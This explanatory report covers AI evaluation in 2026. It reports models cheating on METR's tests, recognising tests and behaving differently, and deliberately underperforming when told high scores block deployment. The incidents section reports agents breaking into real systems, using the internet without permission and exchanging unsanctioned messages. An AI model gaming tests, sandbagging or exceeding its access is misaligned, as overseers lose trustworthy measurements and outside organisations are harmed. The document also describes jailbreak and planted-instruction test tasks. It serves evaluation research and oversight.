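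A tester can catch some mistakes by first reproducing a known result. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, did this before publishing its own coding scores. Its *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* describes how staff fixed several faults in the testing software and then reproduced the scores that OpenAI had reported for GPT-5.4. This shows that the two set-ups match, but it can't reveal a flaw in the benchmark itself, since both testers would get the same wrong answer. OpenAI later found that about 30% of this benchmark was broken.

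### How the treatment of cheating changed a result

When METR tried to measure the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, the model's frequent cheating made its results hard to score. METR defines cheating as exploiting a bug in the test or using a method that the task forbids. It detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same harness. METR (2026) published three estimates of Sol's 50% time horizon.

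| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counts as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counts as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range that METR trusts |

Suppose a model attempts ten long tasks. It solves four honestly, cheats on four and fails two. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 80% if it counts as success, and 67% (four out of six) if the tester leaves out the cheating attempts. METR usually counts cheating as failure, so the estimated 50% time horizon would be shorter than these tasks. Under either of the other rules, it would be longer.

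All three rules for scoring cheating have drawbacks. A model that cheats on a task might have been able to solve it properly, so counting the attempt as a failure can understate its ability. Counting it as a success gives the model credit for a different skill. Leaving out Sol's cheating attempts left METR with no data on several of the most informative long tasks, and the resulting interval runs from less than two working days to more than five working years.

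METR called none of the three numbers robust. It still concluded that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models in software and research, relying on the long-term trend and on other scores that OpenAI had shared. This judgement is reasonable but no longer an independent measurement, because part of the evidence came from the developer. OpenAI also had the right to approve METR's post. METR says the review changed none of its conclusions, and warns readers against treating the evaluation as formal oversight.

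Two testers who use the same rule for counting cheating could still get different results. METR believes that the amount of cheating depends partly on the harness's prompts and the exact wording of the tasks. Testers also have to notice cheating before they can apply the rule to it.

### Models that recognise a test

A model may behave well in a test because it can tell that it is being tested. This evaluation awareness is a harder problem for assessors than cheating, which leaves traces in the record. Several groups have tried to measure evaluation awareness, which could widen the evaluation gap between test results and behaviour in use.

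*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) uses 746 records of AI systems at work, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. The researchers showed these to 12 models and asked each model up to five questions about every record, such as whether it came from a benchmark or a real user. The more answers that pointed to a test, the higher the record's score. The researchers then measured how often a model gave a randomly chosen test record a higher score than a randomly chosen real one. A model that guessed would do this 50% of the time.

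The 12 models succeeded between 76% and 89% of the time, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest. Within each of the three commercial families, the newest model did best. The success rate of OpenAI's models rose from 78% to 83% over three releases, and that of Google's models rose from 76% to 87%.

These measurements also depend on method. The best questions for one model were poor for another, and a fixed set of questions would have understated some models' ability by up to eight points. Every model also rated conversations written by Claude models as more realistic than those written by GPT or Gemini models, so a tester who used mostly Claude conversations as examples of real use could make the models look better at spotting tests than they are. Li and colleagues partly corrected for this.

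The experiment measures whether a model can recognise a test when asked, but a model might never consider the question on its own. The researchers therefore treat the results as an upper limit. This limit holds only if the models answered honestly, which nobody has tested.

Li and colleagues cite evidence that models mention being tested without being prompted. In Anthropic's report on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the share of cases where the model did this rose from 20% to 80% during training. They also cite experiments in which altering the activity inside a model that corresponds to awareness of being tested changed its safety-related behaviour. This is stronger evidence than a model's remarks because it suggests that the awareness affects what a model does.

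Some tests are already unusable on newer models. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that an outside evaluator declined to judge a frontier model's alignment, meaning whether it pursues the aims its developers intended. The model had mentioned being tested so often that the results were unreliable. METR also observed GPT-5.6 Sol doing substantial reasoning about its test environment.

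### Deliberate underperformance

A model that recognises a test of dangerous abilities might also do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) describes how assessors generally assume that a low score means low ability, and how sandbagging makes that assumption wrong in the cases where it matters most.

*Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers told a model to give wrong answers whenever the right answer might provide dangerous information. The model did so, although it gave the correct answers under other instructions. This shows that a developer could make a model selectively fail a safety test.

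In the other experiment, researchers gave a model the goal of advancing mathematics and let it know that it would not be deployed if it got more than 50% of the answers right. They didn't tell it to fail, but it scored lower than it did without that information and wrote in its reasoning that it needed to underperform. Because the researchers had practically given the model a motive, the result can't be used to estimate how often models deliberately underperform in ordinary tests. It does show that a few sentences of context can lower a model's score without changing its ability.

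For the newest models, cheating that raises scores is better documented than deliberate failure. METR caught GPT-5.6 Sol cheating in ways that would have raised its score. This offers little reassurance about deliberate failure, because cheating is easier to notice than a wrong answer that a model could have got right. Testers can compare scores with and without an incentive to fail, but this only works if they know what acts as an incentive for the model.

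### From a good score to a real laboratory

Even a fair and accurate test score may not show what a model can do in practice. The largest attempt to check this was in biology. By early 2025, OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of expert virologists on written questions about laboratory problems in their own specialities, but it wasn't clear whether the model would help a novice in an actual laboratory.

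*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience. Half could use only the internet, and the other half could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety filters switched off. Participants worked alone on five tasks that together resemble the work of producing a virus, in 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. The people who judged the results didn't know who had used AI.

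The main outcome was whether participants completed the three central tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The difference is far from statistically significant, and two more successes in the AI group would have reversed it.

The trial had so few successes that it could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they saw, they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The other results slightly favour AI. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without, and the AI group got further at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. When the researchers pooled all the tasks after the trial, their best estimate was that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

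Much the same models had appeared to help novices far more with tasks done on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices difficult biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without. The study was smaller, with 57 participants, but its confidence interval, from 2.63 to 6.87, lies entirely above Hong and colleagues' plausible range. Practical laboratory work seems to need something that written answers don't easily supply. In the laboratory trial, both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model.

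Elicitation probably played a part too. In Zhang and colleagues' study, the models often did better alone than novices did with their help, so the novices were not using the models' full abilities. In the laboratory, 40% of the AI group never uploaded a photograph to a model.

The trial ran from June to August 2025, and its result applies only to the models of that time. Participants started with systems such as o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5. GPT-5 arrived on day 28 and Claude Opus 4.1 on day 35, with only a few sessions left. An organiser of the trial, writing for METR (2026), counted four frontier releases during it and called the result a snapshot of mid-2025. The paper came out in February 2026, six months after the last session. Later models may give better practical advice, and people may have become better at using them. Hong and colleagues warn against reading their result as a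 worst case.

The trial may also have made the work look easier than it would be for a real attacker, because participants had a fully equipped laboratory and the materials, and never had to combine the separate tasks into one project.

Repeating such a trial for every release is impractical, since this one took a team of four more than a year and cost $1.9 million. The METR post suggests running one about every six months and using the results to check the quicker tests. Companies once relied on benchmarks to rule out danger, because a model that scored below experts was unlikely to be much use to a novice. Models now score above experts, so benchmarks can no longer rule out danger in this way.

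A shared result of this kind can reduce disagreement. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters' estimates of biological risk became notably closer after they saw the trial's results and each other's predictions. Closer estimates aren't necessarily more accurate, especially if everyone is looking at the same outdated models.

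### Why companies' risk thresholds don't match

Developers turn this evidence into a few labels. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) treats the flagship model, Sol, and two cheaper models, Terra and Luna, as "High" in cybersecurity and in biological and chemical risk, but not in self-improvement. The same label thus covers both the flagship and the least capable of the three. Anthropic has used numbered AI Safety Levels, and Zhang and colleagues note that the company's own trials with novices helped move Claude Opus 4 to Level 3. Officials have no conversion table for judging whether OpenAI's "High" is more or less dangerous than Anthropic's Level 3.

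Test scores are hard to compare partly because companies write their own definitions and choose their own tests. They don't agree on how much help is too much, and Hong and colleagues note that experts don't either. If novices' success rate rose from 5% to 10%, a company whose threshold was a doubling would raise the alarm, but one whose threshold was an increase of 15 percentage points would not.

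Companies can also set the burden of proof differently. Suppose two companies draw the line at a doubling of novices' success and look at the range from 0.74 to 2.62 in the laboratory trial. One applies its label only when it has shown that a model crosses the line, so it leaves its model unlabeled and adds no safeguards. The other applies the label unless it can rule this out. Since 2.62 is above 2, it can't, so it labels its model and adds safeguards.

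A more cautious company can therefore give its model a more alarming label. If governments ranked models by these labels, they would penalise developers for admitting uncertainty. Comparing the underlying results would be fairer, but only if the companies had run the same tests in the same way, and few have.

### What imperfect tests can still establish

Defenders of benchmarks reply that an imperfect test can still be useful. A bathroom scale that reads two kilos too high still shows who is heavier. The evidence on capabilities largely supports them. Desai and colleagues found that many different benchmarks rank models in similar orders, for both older and newer models. SWE-bench Pro is flawed, but a model that passes 80% of its tasks is almost certainly a better programmer than one that passes 23%.

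Rankings are less reliable for models that score close together, because a change of harness or prompt can reverse their order. They are even less reliable for safety, where rankings often differ. A ranking also doesn't show whether any of the models is dangerous, since the order could be the same whether all of them were harmless or all of them could help someone build a weapon.

Tests are most useful when they reveal a capability. If a model breaks into a realistic copy of a company network, it has that ability, even if the rest of the benchmark is poor. The testers only need to check that it didn't exploit a flaw in the test or reproduce a memorized solution.

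A failure to find anything is much harder to interpret. Suppose that a model fails a dangerous task in all of 100 independent attempts. If its true success rate were 3%, the chance of seeing no success would be

0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05,

or about one in 20. The testers can therefore be fairly confident that the rate is below 3%, but not that it is zero. An attacker with a model that succeeds 3% of the time would have a 95% chance of at least one success in 100 attempts. Running 1,000 attempts without a success would lower the limit to about 0.3%.

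That calculation also assumes that the attacker uses the same harness and prompts as the testers, and that the model tries equally hard for both. With a better harness, the true rate might be 30%, and more attempts with the testers' harness would not reveal it.

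## Tests that countries ran together or against each other

When two testers publish different scores for the same model, outsiders can rarely find out why. Since 2024, a network of government institutes has run joint tests and compared findings afterwards, so its reports show how much competent teams disagree and why. Governments also test models from rival countries, but the two sides don't compare findings, and their results are harder to reconcile.

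### The network of AI institutes

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes first met in San Francisco in November 2024. Its members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. China is not a member. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) listed the same ten members in July 2026 in *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement*.

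In December 2025, after talks in San Diego, the members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* describes this as a renewed focus on measurement and names the UK as coordinator. The new name fits the network's earlier work, because its first three joint exercises studied how to test models and none tried to decide whether a model was safe to release.

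| | Pilot, 2024 | Languages, 2025 | Agents, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | Llama 3.1 405B | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B | Two unnamed models for fraud and data leaks, two for hacking |
| Tasks | Maths, reading and a multilingual test | Harmful requests and jailbreaks | Fraud, data leaks and hacking |
| Languages | 14 in one of the three tests | 10 | 9 for fraud and data leaks |
| Who ran the main tests | US, UK and Singapore | Singapore | Singapore; UK, EU and Australia for hacking |
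| US among the participants | Yes | No | No |

### Three institutes test one model

For the pilot, the American, British and Singaporean institutes all tested Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta. One benchmark was GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. All three teams first showed the model eight worked examples, and the Americans and Singaporeans used the same eight. Singapore AISI's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) gives the first results as 96.4% for the US, 94.8% for the UK and 89.9% for Singapore.

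The teams then shared their code and read the model's answers together. They had set different limits on answer length, and their software extracted the final answer from the text in different ways. After they fixed these differences, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%. Anyone who saw only Singapore's first score would have thought the model got one problem in ten wrong, when it was closer to one in 26.

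The scores differed even more on a reading test, SQuAD2.0, where the US team got 82.7, Singapore 77.5 and the UK 73.3. The American team had told the model to reason step by step and had spent time improving its instructions, while the other two used basic instructions. The American score is probably the better guide to what a skilled user could get out of the model, and the British score to what a casual user would get. To close the gap, the teams would have to agree beforehand which of these to measure, because nobody had made a mistake that debugging could fix.

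The institutes chose these easy tests to practise working together, and acknowledged that at least two of the three were probably saturated. The multilingual test, which only the American team ran, was flawed because its worked examples were in English whatever the language of the question. The model did much worse in Swahili and Yoruba than in English, and the examples may explain some of that gap.

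### Ten languages, with human and automated graders

The next exercise tested whether safeguards still work in languages other than English. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes how Singapore gave two models prompts about crime, privacy and copyright, along with attempts to override the models' instructions. The institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts. People fluent in each language and another AI model then both marked the replies as acceptable or not.

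Human graders judged an average of 85.1% of one model's replies acceptable and 73.7% of the other's. The institutes don't say which model was which. The models did slightly worse in most languages than in English, except on privacy, where English scored about 8 points below the best other language for one model and about 14 points below it for the other. Jailbreaks were the most likely to draw unacceptable replies. In Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, at least one model handled only about half of them acceptably.

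The automated grader disagreed with human graders on 18.9% of the Japanese replies, 15.0% of the Telugu ones and 10.6% of the Mandarin ones. These disagreements tended to run in the same direction. If all of them did, the choice of grader alone could move the Japanese score by almost 19 points. Most often, the tested model opened with a warning but then gave harmful content, and the automated grader accepted the reply because of the warning. In one case, a user asked whether they could run a DNA test on a lock of hair from a named man. The model explained what the test would require and suggested asking a lawyer. The automated grader passed this reply, but the human grader failed it.

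Translation caused errors that graders could not fix. Canada's institute translated its Cantonese prompts for Hong Kong readers but judged the replies by the law and customs that apply to Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. One prompt concerned the copyright in T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, which had expired in Canada in 2016, so a helpful answer broke no Canadian law and the prompt no longer tested anything. Singapore AISI's *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* adds that reviewers found room for interpretation even within a single language.

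Singapore's prominent role has drawn criticism. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) calls the exercise an "extractive collaboration" from Kenya's point of view. Kenya's team marked the Kiswahili replies and wrote the section on them, but it didn't choose the models or define the measures, and it never repeated the test. The criticism seems fair for that exercise, though several richer countries had much the same role. In the next exercise, Kenya wrote ten of the fraud tasks and the tools for them.

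### Testing agents together

*Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports on the two halves of the third exercise, which tested agents. Singapore led the half on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, which used 156 tasks in each of nine languages. Some tasks were openly criminal, and others were harmless requests with a trap, such as a file containing a hidden instruction to send money to a stranger.

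The better agent passed about 46% of the tasks on average and the other about 23%. Failing a task didn't always mean doing harm. On the harmless tasks, an agent also failed if it refused to help, and on some of them it failed if it couldn't use the tools. In English, agents broke down on roughly 30% of the harmless tasks. Suppose an agent completes 50 of 100 such tasks safely, breaks down on 30 and does something harmful on 20. It fails half the tasks but does harm on only 20% of them. A more capable model might break down less often and so look safer without being any more careful.

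Translation was harder than before because the institutes also had to translate parts of the tools' code. They sometimes changed a name in a task but not in the matching tool, which made the tool fail. The two automated graders also did worse. One disagreed with human graders on 15% to 36% of tasks, depending on the language, and the other on 23% to 41%. Both were usually more lenient than the human graders, but stricter in Mandarin.

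For the hacking half, the British, European and Australian teams ran two open models on two sets of security puzzles and changed one setting at a time. The choice of puzzle set had the largest effect on the results, and most of the other changes made little difference. Neither rewording the agent's instructions nor removing one of its tools had a significant effect. Making the output more random lowered one model's success rate but not the other's.

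When the teams doubled the text allowance for one of these models, it solved hardly any more of the harder puzzles, even though it had used up its original allowance on about 81% of those it failed. Without this extra test, a tester might have concluded that the model needed a larger allowance. But the teams made only fairly modest changes to the settings, and the two ARC-AGI-3 scores for GPT-6 Astra show that a bigger change to the harness can move a result by 36 points or more.

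On the easier set of 79 puzzles, one model solved 45 in some of its ten attempts but not in others, so a single attempt at any of those 45 would have been weak evidence of whether the model could solve it. The uncertainty shrank over the first five attempts and then levelled off. The exercise on languages and the main tests on fraud and leaks had both relied on a single run, so small differences between languages in those results may be due to chance.

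### What the institutes agree on

By February 2026 the members had agreed on eight general principles, according to UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. Testers should, for example, state their purpose before they start, report their methods fully enough for others to repeat the work, include uncertainty estimates and consider different languages. The members hadn't agreed on how much a tester should disclose about dangerous capabilities, or how strictly everyone should follow the same report template.

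The network (NAAIMES) issued its first detailed guidance in July, when its members met in Seoul. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) addresses the problem that the SQuAD2.0 scores had exposed. It recommends that everyone comparing models grade the answers in the same way. It also recommends that testers keep the prompt fixed if they want to know which model performs better on a given prompt, but adapt it to each model if they want to know the most a model can do.

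Testers who adapt prompts may be tempted to keep adjusting them until the score looks good. The guidance therefore calls for three separate sets of questions: a handful for exploring, 70% to 80% for tuning prompts, and the remaining 20% to 30% only for the final score. Scoring on fewer questions makes the result less precise. If a benchmark has 200 questions and a tester keeps 50 for the end, a score of 80% has a margin of error of about 11 points either way, compared with about 5.5 points for the full 200. Two institutes that both followed the rule could differ by several points through chance alone. The percentages are a rule of thumb, and the guidance allows a smaller tuning share when the benchmark is very large.

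Other advice comes from problems that came up in the exercises. Testers should check automated graders against human judgements, run each question several times and record whether the safeguards were on. Before the main test, they should try to roughly reproduce the developer's published scores, in case they have been sent a degraded version of the model.

The guidance doesn't cover agents, attempts to break safeguards, trials of whether a model helps people do harm, or how to interpret results. International assessors most need help with these subjects. For now the network has agreed on how to run the simpler tests, and following that advice is voluntary. UK AISI expects the members to turn to agents next.

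Members have also published their own views on the open questions. Canada's industry department, ISED, argues in *What information should AI evaluators share?* that testers should disclose enough for others to understand and trust a result. UK AISI summarises the Canadian position as being open about purpose and method but keeping jailbreaks and hazardous test questions secret.

### Joint tests before release

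The joint exercises used models that were already public or did not name them. In late 2024, however, US AISI and UK AISI tested OpenAI's o1 before its release on 5 December. They ran separate tests designed to complement each other and gave OpenAI their findings before the launch. They also published an overview and a technical report.

Cooperation now depends more on permission from Washington. LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* reports that in October 2026, after lobbying by the UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, the White House dropped its request that American officials review new models before the UK institute sees them. Narayan was confident that the institute would be able to test the latest models, but he wouldn't call the arrangement permanent. NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* quotes him as saying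 that a country has to be "clear-eyed" about relying on someone else's technology.

The two institutes still work together on methods, and the network's guidance cites their joint paper on how to read test records. But sharing methods is very different from sharing unreleased models, and the network doesn't give its other members a right to the early access that either country has to those models.

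### How far behind are Chinese models?

The United States also tests Chinese models, without Chinese participation. According to NIST, the administration's AI Action Plan requires CAISI to evaluate them and publish the results. CAISI is also supposed to assess the state of international competition, and it belongs to an agency that promotes American leadership in AI. It therefore has a stake in the results, as DeepSeek does when it tests its own models.

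In April 2026 CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model, and concluded that it trailed the leading American models by about eight months, because it performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier (CAISI, 2026). In DeepSeek's own results, the model was level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old. If time horizons double every four months, the leading model can handle tasks about 1.4 times as long as DeepSeek's model can if the lag is two months, and four times as long if it is eight.

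CAISI's method treats models as students and tasks as exam questions. Each model has an ability *θ* and each task a difficulty *δ*, and the model's chance of solving the task is

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^−(*θ* − *δ*)).

CAISI estimates model abilities and task difficulties from all the results together and puts the abilities on a scale where 200 extra points triple a model's odds of solving a task. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, so GPT-5.5 should solve about 93% of the tasks that DeepSeek V4 Pro has a 50% chance of solving.

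A single ability score works best when models have similar strengths and weaknesses, but these models have different ones. DeepSeek V4 Pro beat Opus 4.6 on all three maths benchmarks but solved 32% of the hacking tasks, compared with 46% for Opus. The table shows how the comparison changes with the tasks. Its figures are simple averages of CAISI's published percentages, not CAISI's own calculation.

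| Tasks counted | Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Five subject areas, equally weighted | 70.7% | 63.1% |
| Nine benchmarks, equally weighted | 76.9% | 72.1% |
| Maths and natural science only | 88.8% | 90.6% |
| Hacking, abstract reasoning and CAISI's private coding test only | 56.3% | 40.7% |

On maths and science, the Chinese model is slightly ahead of an American model released about two months earlier, but it is far behind on the last group of tasks. CAISI gives each of its five subject areas the same weight, so three maths benchmarks together count as much as one hacking benchmark. Giving each benchmark the same weight would also be defensible.

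There are good reasons to take CAISI's figure seriously. It fixed its list of benchmarks in advance, so it couldn't drop the ones that made DeepSeek look good. Two of the nine were not public, so models were less likely to have trained on their questions. Such training could explain why a model does better on well-known tests. CAISI also reproduced DeepSeek's own score on GPQA Diamond, so it probably set the model up properly. And it reported that DeepSeek's model was cheaper to use than a comparable American one on five of seven benchmarks, a result it would be unlikely to publish if its aim were propaganda. The main weakness is that CAISI wrote the private coding test and hasn't released it, so outsiders can't check whether it suits American models better.

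Other published estimates of the lag are shorter. Epoch AI, a research organisation, puts it at about four months. The UK institute estimates four to seven months, but only for cyber tasks. These estimates don't refute one another because they measure different things. Some compare Chinese models with American ones, while others compare open-weight models with closed ones. Companies outside China, including the makers of all three models named in the network's exercises, also publish weights.

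The choice of reference model matters as much as the choice of tasks. CAISI compares public releases, so its estimate of the gap is too small if an American company keeps its best model in-house for several months, and too large if a Chinese company does. The lag also measures how old the matching American model is, not how long a Chinese developer would need to catch up with the current leader.

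The estimate is also dated. CAISI tested an earlier Chinese model, Kimi K2 Thinking, and found it only modestly better than a previous DeepSeek model. CAISI had stopped publishing its assessments by the time Moonshot released Kimi K3, which rivalled the best American models on some tasks, so the most informative public series on the gap between American and Chinese models doesn't cover it.

Chinese researchers also assess frontier risks, including those of American models. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, from Shanghai AI Laboratory, compared Chinese and foreign models against warning levels for dangers such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and self-replication. It found that none had crossed its "red lines" by mid-2025. CAISI was measuring how capable the models are, so the two results don't contradict each other. A model can be eight months behind in capability and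 still be more dangerous than the leader if its safeguards are weaker, but a third government couldn't tell from either country's headline result whether that was so.

### Standards under way

In the United States, CAISI asked for comments until 31 March 2026 on NIST AI 800-2, a draft on automated benchmarks. The network's guidance builds on this draft and refers readers to it for much of the detail. American officials have therefore shaped the shared method even though the United States did not take part in two of the three exercises.

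NIST announced that its consortium of companies and researchers is also preparing "zero drafts", early versions of standards that it will pass on to private standards organisations. Both the Chinese and the American standards bodies take part in the joint ISO and IEC committee on AI, which gives China a say there that it doesn't have in the network.

The European Union's Code of Practice has more legal weight, because companies can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. It requires evaluations to be reproducible, to be sound in themselves (internal validity) and to produce results that hold in real use (external validity). External validity is hard to achieve, as the trial of novices in a biology laboratory showed.

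Companies have also begun to work on shared terms. In mid-2026 Anthropic and partners announced a common scale for the severity of safeguard failures. The joint exercise on agents shows why such a scale could be useful. Graders recorded whether an agent had completed a harmful task or only part of it, but the overall pass rate counts both as failures. A government deciding whether to act on a report would want to know which had happened.

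Some scientists want rules for how tests are run, after models broke out of test environments and into other organisations' systems. In October 2026, around 400 scientists from 34 countries called for an international body to set containment standards and keep a register of serious incidents, according to Report's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* (2026). They want the most capable models to start with no connection to outside networks.

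### Would one common standard help?

Supporters of a common standard argue that governments can't discuss a risk sensibly if each measures it differently. *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few* (Finlay, 2026) compares the present situation to regulating road safety without crash tests. Finlay, who heads the non-profit Partnership on AI, suggests linking the institutes' network to the UN Panel so that more countries have a say in what testers measure. Her model is aviation, where governments replaced differing national rules with a single framework in 1944.

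But by 1944 people had been flying aeroplanes for four decades and agreed on what a crash was. AI testers are still discovering basic faults in their methods. If the three institutes had turned their 2024 pilot into a standard, governments might now be required to report scores on GSM8K, on which an open model was already scoring about 96%. A standard based on the agent exercise might have counted an agent's clumsy mistakes as dangerous behaviour. The network seems aware of the risk of setting standards too early, since it began with the best-understood tests and left agents for later.

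The other objection is that whoever writes the standard may gain from it. In the DeepSeek comparison, China would officially be eight months behind if CAISI's tasks became the standard and two months behind if DeepSeek's did, even if neither side cheated. NIST's consortium openly aims to promote American AI as well as to improve measurement, so a Chinese official would have reason to be wary of its drafts. Smaller countries could lose out in less visible ways, for instance if the standard tested safeguards only in English and their citizens used a model in Telugu.

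Both objections are much stronger against common tasks than against common reporting. A rule that every score must come with the model version, the prompts, the answer limits, the number of runs and the grading method wouldn't favour any country or lock in any benchmark. It would also have revealed the cause of Singapore's low maths score without weeks of meetings. The network's members already accept most of this in principle, and Chinese testers could follow the rule without China joining the network.

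Rival countries could each choose half of the tasks for a comparison, and both could run all of them. CAISI has done part of this by publishing DeepSeek's chosen benchmarks next to its own, so readers can see that the two sets give different results. A fuller version would need private tasks from both countries and a way to run them without leaking the questions.

The political prospects for anything broader than a reporting format are poor. Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, wants a "single set of global principles and standards" and plans to make the subject the main focus of the UK's G20 presidency. Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* reports that Trump dismissed worldwide regulation of AI as a "globalist scheme". A reporting format would require much less of governments than a global standard, and technical staff could adopt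 it without waiting for their leaders to agree.

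## Incidents of 2026: who knew what, and when

Between April and July 2026, AI agents being tested or trained broke into the computer systems of several companies and an Australian government agency, although nobody had told them to attack real targets. The incidents are important evidence of what frontier AI can do outside a test, and their dates show how long such evidence takes to reach the people affected, governments and the public.

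### Four dates for each case

In June an OpenAI agent researching medical spending got into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. In July OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Anthropic found that its models had entered three organisations' systems during hacking tests. Google's Gemini had done the same to three companies. Agents that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing also targeted real people and organisations.

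The days in the table are counted from the start of each event. If a company gave only the month, the range covers the whole month.

| Case | Event | Developer or tester found out | Those affected heard | The public heard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare portal (OpenAI) | 19 June | By 12 August (54 days) | 10 September (83 days) | 24 September (97 days) |
| Hugging Face (OpenAI) | 11–13 July | 20 July (9 days) | Noticed the attack itself; heard from OpenAI by 21 July (10 days) | 16 July from Hugging Face (5 days); 21 July from OpenAI (10 days) |
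| Anthropic's earliest case | April | 24 July (85–114 days) | 27 July (88–117 days) | 30 July (91–120 days) |
| Gemini (Google) | May | Late July (7–13 weeks) | No public date | 18 September (110–140 days) |
| UK institute | 25–28 July | 28 July (3 days) | GitHub, before 4 August | 4 August (10 days) |

The Medicare dates up to the notice are in Australian time and come from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which reconstructs the case from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages. In the United States it was still 18 June when the agent got in. Counted from that date, OpenAI took 84 days to tell the government.

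The public heard about the Hugging Face and UK cases within ten days, and about the other three after roughly three months or more. In Anthropic's earliest case, the company itself did not know about the incident for nearly all of that time. In the Medicare case, the public heard after 97 days, at most 54 of which passed before OpenAI noticed.

### Records that nobody had read

OpenAI's public admission on 21 July prompted Anthropic to look for similar cases. Two days later it began searching the records of 141,006 of its test runs, and by the next day it had found all three incidents. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) acknowledges that the company and Irregular, the firm that ran the test environments, could have reviewed the records more thoroughly. The two victims that Anthropic managed to reach hadn't noticed the incidents either.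 Almost all of Anthropic's delay came before it noticed them. Once it knew, it took three days to send out notices and six to publish.

Hugging Face, by contrast, detected the attack on its systems before OpenAI did. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) described an intrusion by AI agents and said the company had reported it to law enforcement, but Hugging Face didn't know which model was behind it. OpenAI realised that the agents were its own on 20 July, after a security alert the day before. By then the attack had been public for four days.

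OpenAI could have acted sooner. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an internal team saw agents use the internet without permission and exchange messages in late May. The leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July didn't know about the message exchange, and the tests resumed. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several signs that the company missed or failed to act on. One team therefore had some of the relevant information about six weeks before the breach, so OpenAI failed to pass on what it knew as well as to notice warning signs.

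Outsiders have checked only part of that story. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, another independent research organisation, to examine the period from 7 to 13 July. That is about a tenth of the 69 days in OpenAI's own timeline, which runs from 12 May to 19 July, and it excludes the warnings in May.

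The first public account also changed. On 21 July OpenAI (2026) wrote that the attack involved a "pre-release model", which readers could have taken to mean an upcoming product. A week later it explained that the model was a research prototype never intended for release. An assessor who knew only OpenAI's public products couldn't have examined the model that did most of the damage.

AISI found its incident after three days, when general security monitoring picked up unusual data transfers. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) acknowledges that the discovery came this way because the institute had no monitoring built to watch this kind of test as it ran. Before AISI noticed, an agent had submitted malicious code to an open-source project. Sinan Can Demir, a student in Texas, spotted the danger and warned the project's maintainer, according to SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain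 attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026).

AISI, a government institute with no product to protect, then published within a week and named the models, which it had not done in its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. Anthropic published about as quickly, so the UK case stands out mainly for early detection.

### The month before OpenAI told Australia

OpenAI knew about the Medicare breach for at least 29 days before it told Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal. During that time it published its report on Hugging Face.

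On 6 October Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised to an Australian parliamentary committee and explained the delay. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* quotes him as saying the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first. According to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*, he also said staff had thought of the breach as a technical matter and wanted to contact their technical counterparts. The staff wrote to Services Australia's address for security tips from the public.

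This looks more like poor judgement than concealment, and there was no clear rule to correct it. A company determined to hide the breach would be unlikely to have sent the email, and Kwon agreed that Services Australia might never have discovered the breach without it. But the explanation comes from OpenAI, and the documents released since then are the government's, so they can't show what OpenAI's staff discussed in August.

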